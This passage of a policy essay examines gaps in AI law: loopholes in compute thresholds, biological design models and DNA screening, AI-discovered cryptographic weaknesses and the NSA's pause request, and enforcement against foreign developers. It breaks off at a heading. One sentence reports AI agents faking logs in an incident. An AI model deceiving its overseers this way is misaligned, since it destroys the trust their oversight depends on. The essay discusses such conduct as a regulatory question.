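The simplest loophole is fine-tuning. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10²⁵. Each run is below the 10²⁶ threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. It was unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted the total. California's SB 53 does, which largely closes the loophole there. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because they found a statistically significant gain of about 2 percent in general performance at roughly that level.

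The 15 percent cut-off makes sense for general ability but less so for a particular danger. The same paper shows that fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of the original compute can greatly improve a model at narrow tasks such as mathematics. If a developer used a similar amount to make a model better at hacking, the change would fall below the cut-off.

Developers can also reuse one model to train another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Related methods use a trained model to speed up the early training of a new one. The student's training may be short, and its compute total doesn't normally include the teacher's. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so a model that would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations from scratch might take only 5 × 10²⁵. They suggest that regulators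 account for this reduction when they calculate a student's compute.

Multiplying every student model's compute total by ten would be too harsh, because reuse saves at most a factor of ten. A legislature could instead cover any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, which the final RAISE Act does not do. This would still leave out students whose teachers are also below the threshold.

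Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and then continuing its training. The larger model starts with what the smaller one learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute. At the top of that range, a model that would normally take 4 × 10²⁶ operations would take just under 10²⁶. A rule could add the compute for the original model and for the expansion, then adjust the total for the saving. The adjustment is the difficult step, because regulators would need to know how much a particular developer had saved.

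A trained model can use more inference compute, the computation it uses when it answers or acts, without adding to its training total. For example, it can reason for longer, or make many attempts and choose the best. Ord reports that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. By this estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute on a task.

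Using more computing power to answer a question doesn't help with every task, and performance often stops improving after a while. It helps most with mathematics, programming and other work where the model can check its answers. It is too expensive for a company to offer to millions of customers for every question, but someone seeking help with a weapon may need only a few very good answers and could afford to spend heavily on each.

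Pistillo and Villalobos say that regulators should take inference compute into account when they set and apply thresholds. This is difficult in practice because a user often decides how much inference compute to use after the developer has released the model. Ord discusses a two-part threshold that avoids this problem. It would cover models with more than 10²⁶ operations of pre-training, and also models above a much lower figure, such as 10²⁴, if developers had trained them to make good use of long reasoning. The threshold would then cover the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation if it had this training. Ord concedes that such a rule would be more complicated and would blur a clear boundary.

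### Better algorithms and the Claude disclosure

Even a developer that uses none of these techniques can train a better model with the same compute if it has better algorithms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found algorithmic improvements were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. Executive Order 14110 was issued 38 months ago, enough time for slightly more than four doublings. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need only about 5 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, which is below even the EU threshold.

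McCandlish gives the same explanation for Claude, saying that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just more computing power. He added that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, he later clarified that the figure for Claude includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Another participant guessed that the largest Claude models still exceed 10²⁶.

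If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 and must still publish a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model, so it probably didn't require one for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The duty to report critical safety incidents wouldn't apply to these models either, even if one of them injured someone.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He may be right, but he didn't give a compute figure for OpenAI's models, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how much compute other developers use. If both models were below the threshold, OpenAI had no duty to report under SB 53, whether or not the agents' faked logs counted as deception.

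Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects this to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains its models more efficiently. Its support for a rule that would burden it more than most of its rivals is fairly good evidence that it thinks the present threshold is too high.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would impose costs on smaller developers and help the best-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said this was about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations he associates with leading models. The Claude disclosure weakens that comparison, since several leading models were evidently trained with much less compute. His concern about small companies is more serious,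 but a law could address it by also setting a revenue threshold, as the state laws already do for their heavier duties.

### How many models a threshold covers

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as computing power becomes cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how much compute the industry would have. They assumed that developers would divide it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023, then counted the models that would exceed each threshold.

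| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

No reliable count exists for late 2026, because developers generally keep their compute figures secret. The Claude disclosure suggests that the forecast for 10²⁶ may be too high. Kumar and Manning assumed that growing computing power would go into larger training runs, but some developers have made frontier models without larger runs.

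*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. This mostly measures the cost of running a model, so it can't be converted directly into training compute. But it shows how quickly an ability can become cheap enough for many more people to use, even if no additional model crosses a legal threshold.

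Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, so a regulator would have a much steadier workload.

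But a relative threshold covers only the largest models. If Sacks is right that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, this rule would set the threshold at about 10²⁶ and leave out most of the year's Claude models. One company could also raise the threshold for its rivals by training an enormous model. Since compute figures are usually secret, a developer might not know whether the law applied to it until a competitor reported a larger training run to the regulator.

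Erben and colleagues distinguish two purposes for a compute threshold. If it is meant to single out the newest models for study, it should rise as training runs grow. If it is meant to cover every model with a certain level of ability, it should fall as algorithms improve. They chose the first purpose and recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that the authorities could concentrate on roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That was a reasonable response to limited staff in 2025, but after the Claude disclosure it looks like a mistake, because it would remove the automatic presumption of systemic risk from some of the models the Commission most needs to examine.

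Some researchers are looking for a better measure than compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to use pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what they know about writing code and solving scientific problems.

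### SB 1047 and the argument over a first filter

The most prominent political fight over compute thresholds concerned California's SB 1047. An early version would have covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, it would still have covered models that reached the same ability with less compute. The Legislature replaced this test with fixed compute and cost thresholds, which were easier for developers to apply.

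In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information, and a crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light. But his objection applies to SB 53 as well.

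The researcher Sara Hooker argued more broadly in her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, adds that a threshold encourages developers to keep their models just below it without making them safer.

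Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as a first filter, which doesn't have to measure risk accurately as long as it catches most of the models that need a closer look. They accept that test results and risk estimates would be better measures, but say these are harder to obtain and mostly come too late to help regulators decide which models to test. They also argue that algorithms improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold.

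The reply was convincing in 2024, when the most capable models also used the most training compute. A first filter does little harm if it wrongly includes a harmless model, because testing will reveal the mistake, but if it wrongly excludes a dangerous model, nobody may ever test that model. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold works only if models below it are not dangerous and if advanced models need large computing clusters that someone monitors. Frontier models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations make the first condition seriously doubtful for American law. The second could also fail if developers learn to spread a large training run across many small clusters.

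This is a strong reason to lower the threshold and update it regularly, but not a good reason to stop using compute, which is one of the few things a regulator can learn about before a model exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls pre-training compute a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, and instead defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. A law could use compute for early notice and benchmark performance to catch efficient models that fall below the compute threshold.

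### Controls on inference

Regulators could also supervise how people use models after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty possible controls on inference. Some monitor use, for example by recording how much computation each request takes. Others verify a provider's claims, for instance by proving which model produced an answer. A third group restricts what a model can do, through output filters, limits on the number of requests, permissions for an agent's actions, or a switch that stops a running system.

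Ansari rated fifteen of the twenty as deployable now. Another two were two or three years away, two needed further research, and one, measuring the energy each request uses, was still speculative. These ratings are less encouraging than they seem, because "deployable" means only that a large provider already sells the underlying technology. Providers already count tokens for billing, but a regulator would also need to know that they reported the counts honestly and that a user had not split a suspicious job between several accounts.

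The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second person rated seven of the controls and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also tested each control against four kinds of adversary, each with low, medium or high capability: a developer, a company that deploys the model, a user, and someone who fine-tunes or builds on it. Output filters were adequate in two of these twelve combinations, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five.

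The controls work best when an honest company runs the model and the person trying to misuse it has limited skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because the state could falsify the records, remove the filters and ignore an order to stop. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model, although controls on the provider's platform may survive. The ratings assume that a commercial provider runs the model, so they don't apply when people run it on their own computers.

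Monitoring inference also raises privacy concerns because it could expose what individual people ask, whereas a regulator can learn how much compute a company used for training without seeing anyone's conversations. Counting tokens is less intrusive than reading messages, but it can't show whether someone is making a long attempt to prove a theorem or to break into a bank. For now, the compute thresholds in these laws don't count inference. Under the EU code of practice, developers should consider it when they assess systemic risk, but only after a model has come under the rules.

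## Biological design tools and AI code-breaking

Most AI laws apply to a model, a product or a company, but in biology and cryptography the danger may lie in a model's output, such as the design of a harmful protein or the discovery of a mathematical weakness in the encryption that banks use. A model far below any compute threshold can produce this information, which stays dangerous even if whoever produced it never sells it and deletes the model.

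### What biological design models do

A biological design model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. A protein is a chain of chemical units, and their order largely determines its shape and function. Some models predict the shape from the order. Others propose a new sequence for a function that a scientist wants, such as attaching to a tumour cell. Researchers use these models to develop drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes, but similar methods could help someone redesign a toxin or a virus to cause harm.

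Biological design tools are often small models. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, has about 93 million parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/30,000 of California's threshold. Many other models come from university groups, which publish code and weights because journals and funders expect other scientists to be able to repeat the work. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological models in early 2025 and found safeguards against misuse in only about 3 percent.

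Lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to bring such models under the frontier laws, because those laws cover only general-purpose models.

Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, has 40 billion parameters. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and released it free of charge in 2025. By the usual formula, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. The developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data.

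In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used related models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. This shows that a genome designed on a computer can be made into a working virus, but it doesn't show that a model could do the same for a human virus.

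General-purpose models are acquiring some of these abilities too. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that laboratory tests of proteins based on its model's designs showed evidence of binding to all five intended targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. A law that covered only specialised biological models would not apply to the general-purpose model used in this work.

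### The revoked threshold for biological models

The United States briefly had a rule for this problem. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, because a specialised model can become very good at its subject with much less computation.

Epoch AI found in January 2024 that a Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of about six. Because the model was Chinese, an American order could do little about it. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. The order required "companies" to report, so it was doubtful whether a university that trained a similar model would have had to report it.

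Evo 2 came out a month after President Trump revoked the order and would have exceeded its threshold by a factor of about 22. The three state frontier laws contain no biological threshold.

Restoring the threshold would give officials early notice of the largest biological models, but it would still miss AlphaFold 2 and most other academic tools. Lowering it enough to cover those tools would also cover hundreds of harmless research projects.

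### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, which build it from a sequence the customer sends. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and staff investigate any matches and check who the customer is. This screening applies whether the design came from a person or an AI model of any size.

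AI can weaken this check by producing a protein that looks unfamiliar to the software but may still work like the original. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organisations tested this in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used free design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening programs, which could not detect them reliably. After the researchers and the software makers developed updates, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the variants most likely to keep their function.

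The researchers did all this on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many variants would have worked. The 97 percent figure also depends on a computer's prediction of which variants were most likely to work. Still, the study found a real weakness, and the updates fixed much of it.

Screening has a weak legal basis. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it placed no duty on private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, would have the Commerce Department require sellers to screen, regardless of who funds the customer.

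The European Commission proposed mandatory screening of DNA orders in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states before it becomes law. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Under the American framework and the British guidance, a company can lawfully sell DNA to a private customer without screening the order. Companies that screen bear costs that their cheaper rivals avoid, which is a good reason to require every company to screen.

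### How Claude found the weakness in HAWK

Code-breaking has no step equivalent to ordering DNA. Once someone knows how to break a code, an ordinary computer may be enough to do it.

HAWK was a method for producing digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. It was designed to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for adoption by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* also reports, and cost about $100,000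 in computing.

Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so the discovery did no direct harm. Its designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The result was also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could run the attack against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is still choosing its new standards.

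Anthropic chose to publish the attack. If it had kept the attack secret and NIST had adopted HAWK, the company could have weakened a signature method used worldwide, and none of the frontier laws would have required it to tell anyone.

### The NSA's request and the December statement

The next discoveries concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had privately disclosed these discoveries. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods.

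A day later, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, which they planned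 to adopt for their own systems by the first half of 2027.

The statement did not mention a pause, but it cited the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, which suggests the companies had doubts about the NSA's approach.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google had also paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) was less certain that every company had complied.

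The NSA is also considering rules for future work, Reuters' sources said. AI company staff might need government security clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, commercial users might face limits, and the NSA might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions.

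### Whether any law could have required a report

The companies say they reported their findings promptly. Based on what they have made public, neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act required them to, because discovering a weakness is not in itself an incident under either law.

Rules on software vulnerabilities come closer, but they mostly apply to whoever makes the faulty product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers to report flaws in their own products that attackers are exploiting. An AI company that finds a flaw in a mathematical method used by thousands of other companies isn't the manufacturer, and in this case there were no known attacks to report.

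In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for spying. The process governs what federal agencies do with flaws they know about, but puts no duty on the company that found one. China goes further with rules from 2021 that generally bar people who discover a flaw in a network product from publishing it before a fix is available, or from disclosing it to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

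An American president could probably require AI companies to report cryptographic findings without a new statute. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. A new order could rely on the same law, though the next president could quickly revoke the order.

### Whether any law could have required secrecy or a pause

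The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produced or controls. A private company's mathematical discovery doesn't meet that condition merely because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even when a private person works it out independently. Congress has passed no similar law for cryptography or biology.

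The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of an invention described in a patent application. In 1978, at the NSA's request, officials imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. They withdrew the order after protests. The Act would rarely help with an AI discovery, because a company that has found a weakness in a code has little reason to seek a patent, and a mathematical result alone doesn't qualify for one.

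Export controls are more promising for the government. American rules cover certain code-breaking tools and the technology for developing them, and letting a foreign colleague in California see controlled technology can count as an export. But the rules largely exempt published information and basic research intended for publication. Oddly, a company may therefore need a licence to share an unpublished attack with its London office, but not to post the same mathematics online.

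A Dutch case shows how export law can apply to a scientific paper. In 2012 the government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain a licence before sending a study of bird flu to an American journal. He applied under protest and received it. A court upheld the requirement the following year, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the main question. American courts may be less willing to allow such controls. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for encryption code unlawfully restrained speech, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a ruling.

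None of these laws gives the NSA clear power to order a private company to stop doing mathematics. The proposed security clearances could achieve by agreement some of what the law doesn't allow directly. People who receive clearances sign lasting promises of secrecy, and the government can classify work that it controls. Foreign staff usually can't get a clearance, so they would lose access. One of Reuters' sources warned that some cryptographers outside the United States might be barred from seeing their own work.

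The law therefore had a gap, but the government still got much of what it wanted. VandeHei compares the NSA's closer scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. An informal request can work within days, which is an advantage in an emergency. But outsiders can't see the criteria, a company has no order to challenge in court, and a developer that refuses may face no legal penalty.

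### The case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes a slowdown. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest hold the same view.

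Others object to the NSA's proposals more directly. Castro (2026) warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding flaws could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the forbidden work.

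The timing supports the argument against a long pause. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up the American lead while defenders learned nothing new about which codes were weak.

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work, and a pause would keep companies from developing more attacks that could be stolen. That risk justifies a short delay while a company secures its files, but it is a poor reason for an open-ended halt, especially since the companies have already made the discoveries that caused the alarm.

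Goldwasser's argument is weaker in biology. Engineers can replace a code after someone publishes an attack on it, though this may take years. But if someone publishes the design of a dangerous virus, there may be no vaccine, and people can't replace their immune systems. Publishing a flaw in DNA-screening software is closer to the cryptographic case, because the software's makers can update it. Scientific freedom therefore deserves more weight when a finding helps people repair something.

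### Managed access

Instead of publishing dangerous material freely or keeping it secret, a scientist or company can share it only with approved people. Although no AI law required them to, the researchers in the *Science* study worked with screening companies for months before publishing and gave their sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that decides who may see it.

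A university could leave ordinary protein design models open to everyone and check the identity and purpose of anyone who wanted a version trained on data about dangerous viruses. This would burden small laboratories, which would need someone to review applications, and could exclude good scientists in poorer countries who lack well-known institutions to vouch for them. It would also do nothing about models people have already downloaded. For the few models with the most dangerous training data, the burden seems worth accepting.

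### Confidential disclosure

A law could also require companies to disclose certain findings privately. For cryptography, the duty could apply when a developer found a practical weakness in a widely used method. Such a weakness is easier to define than a "dangerous" model, because official standards identify most of the methods that matter. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 might well have met the definition. The weakness in HAWK would not have, since nobody had deployed HAWK, and open publication worked well in that case.

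Deciding who should receive the report is hard. The NSA has unusual expertise, but it also breaks codes and might prefer to keep a weakness secret if it helps the agency spy. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government's process for weighing secrecy against safety is unbalanced, and that NIST should speak for the government on encryption. Letting the NSA see the report first, as proposed, would worsen this conflict of interest. A better rule would send the finding to NIST and the NSA at the same time and set a date after which the discoverer could publish, unless a court agreed to a delay.

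Independent experts can also help. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of 21 cryptographers from several countries, advises on how to disclose a break. Anthropic gave several members a separate set of results on quantum-resistant codes two weeks before publishing it in November 2026. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack was far from threatening NIST's current standards, and advised organisations to continue moving to them. The group also urged AI companies to share which systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies had spent. A duty to report only successful attacks would not cover this information.

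Any authority that received such reports would need people able to judge them. Green points out that results subtler than the HAWK attack are much harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. A similar duty for biology would be even harder to write, because a public list of reportable findings could tell an attacker what to look for. Screening DNA orders is the more practical place to start in biology.

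## Foreign developers, rented computing and international agreements

A law may cover a dangerous model and still achieve little because the developer, its chips or its money are in another country. The gap in such a case is in enforcement, since no authority can make the company obey the law.

### Grounds for jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people and events. States usually claim it on one of three grounds: the conduct happened on their territory, their own citizens or companies were responsible, wherever they acted, or the conduct happened abroad but had substantial effects at home. The last ground is the most disputed, because almost anything on the internet has some effect almost everywhere.

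Suppose a Singaporean company trains a model in Malaysia, and a customer in Brazil uses it to shut down a hospital's computers in Lyon. Malaysia could claim authority over the training, Singapore over the company, Brazil over the attacker and France over the harm. At least one of the four countries probably has a law against the attack, but quite possibly none has a law that required the company to test the model beforehand.

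States can claim authority over foreign companies much more easily than they can use it. Since an international court decided the *Lotus* case in 1927, the accepted rule has been that a state may apply its laws to some conduct abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. French police, for example, can't search an office in Singapore. They have to ask Singapore for help, and it may refuse. Courts in many countries will enforce a foreign award of damages between private parties, but they generally won't collect a foreign government's fines. A regulator therefore needs the company to have something to lose within the regulator's jurisdiction, such as an office, a bank account or customers.

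### The EU AI Act's clauses on foreign companies

The AI Act applies to companies that place a system or model on the EU market, and also to foreign providers and deployers of a system if its output "is used in the Union".

Lawmakers added the output clause to stop companies from avoiding the Act by outsourcing. Without it, a German employer could hire a firm in India to rank its job applicants with a system that met none of the Act's requirements. The clause's scope is unclear because a recital refers to output intended for use in the EU, while the article requires only that the output be used there. If an analyst in São Paulo writes a credit report with AI and a client forwards it to Madrid, the article seems to cover the report, but the recital suggests that the Act doesn't apply.

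The clause does little about dangerous capabilities, because it covers AI systems, not general-purpose models. If the Singaporean company had never offered its model in Europe, the Act's duties on systemic risk would not apply to it, even though the harm occurred in France.

The Act requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the European market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, answers the AI Office's requests, and must resign if the provider appears to be breaking the Act. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The representative gives officials a local contact and some documents, but probably holds few of the company's assets.

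The Commission's best threat against a foreign company is the loss of European customers. It is less clear whether the Act changes how companies behave outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems for Europe and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. With AI, the argument goes, a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU code of practice apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much.

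Both arguments are right about different measures. If a developer removes dangerous material from its training data, the model changes for everyone, but a company can provide filters, monitoring and incident reports in one country and not in another.

### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied tens of billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a search engine for them. The GDPR applies to a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, and several European authorities decided that it applied to Clearview.

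| Authority | Measures against Clearview | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million fine; order to delete data | No sign of payment |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million fine; order to delete data | No sign of payment |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | €20 million fine and order to delete data; €5.2 million more for ignoring the order | No sign of payment |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Fine of about £7.5 million; order to delete data | Before the Court of Appeal |
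| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million fine; up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued | No sign of payment |

The EU fines in the table come to about €96 million, excluding the additional Dutch penalty. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. He was probably right that it can't be enforced as long as the company keeps its staff and money out of Europe. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A criminal case could be a more practical threat than a fine, since a manager who travels to Europe might be arrested.

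Clearview appealed the British fine, and a tribunal cancelled it in 2023, ruling that the GDPR didn't cover the activities of Clearview's customers, which were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that serving foreign governments doesn't exempt a private company from the GDPR, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. It sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal.

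Clearview then appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The appeal concerns the territorial scope of the GDPR (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). Clearview argues that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International, which intervened in the case, says that serving foreign police creates no exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment has been reported as of early December. Even if the regulator wins, it will still have to collect the fine from a company in New York.

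By contrast, Reddit, another American company, withdrew its appeal against a £14.47 million British fine for failing to protect children's data, making the fine final (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Reddit has a London office and sells advertising in Britain, so refusing to pay would harm it far more than it harms Clearview.

American plaintiffs, suing in courts that had power over Clearview, have also got more from the company than European regulators have. In a 2022 settlement under Illinois's biometric privacy law, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the database 23 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million.

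The AI Act has since banned AI systems that build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images. Its maximum fines for this are larger than the GDPR's but no easier to collect.

### European action against DeepSeek

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing the data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though people could reportedly still use the website.

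In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China lawful or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. A regulator has much more influence over those two companies than over DeepSeek because they have a great deal to lose in Germany.

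Italy's competition authority got further with DeepSeek itself. It opened a case in June 2025 because the company did not clearly warn users that its models' answers could be false, and closed it in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. Warnings are easy to improve, so this outcome is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would respond to an order to keep a dangerous model off the market. None of these three actions led to a fine, and none affected the copies of DeepSeek's models that people had already downloaded.

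### How Chinese laboratories could rent restricted chips

The United States has tried to control what foreign developers can build by limiting their access to chips. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, and since November 2023, they have also needed one to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

These rules controlled shipments but did not control use. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that its rules did not apply to providing cloud computing. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

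An American supplier could lawfully ship chips to a data-centre owner in Malaysia. A Chinese laboratory could then rent the chips, send its code and data over the internet, and download the finished model. Nobody needed a licence to supply the computing, because the chips stayed in Malaysia and the laboratory never owned them.

Officials and legislators knew about the problem well before they fixed it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*), but it had not become law by early December. Also in January, a rule published in the Federal Register required companies that wanted to sell certain chips to China to list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places, but it did not cover chips in Malaysia.

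### The November 2026 rule

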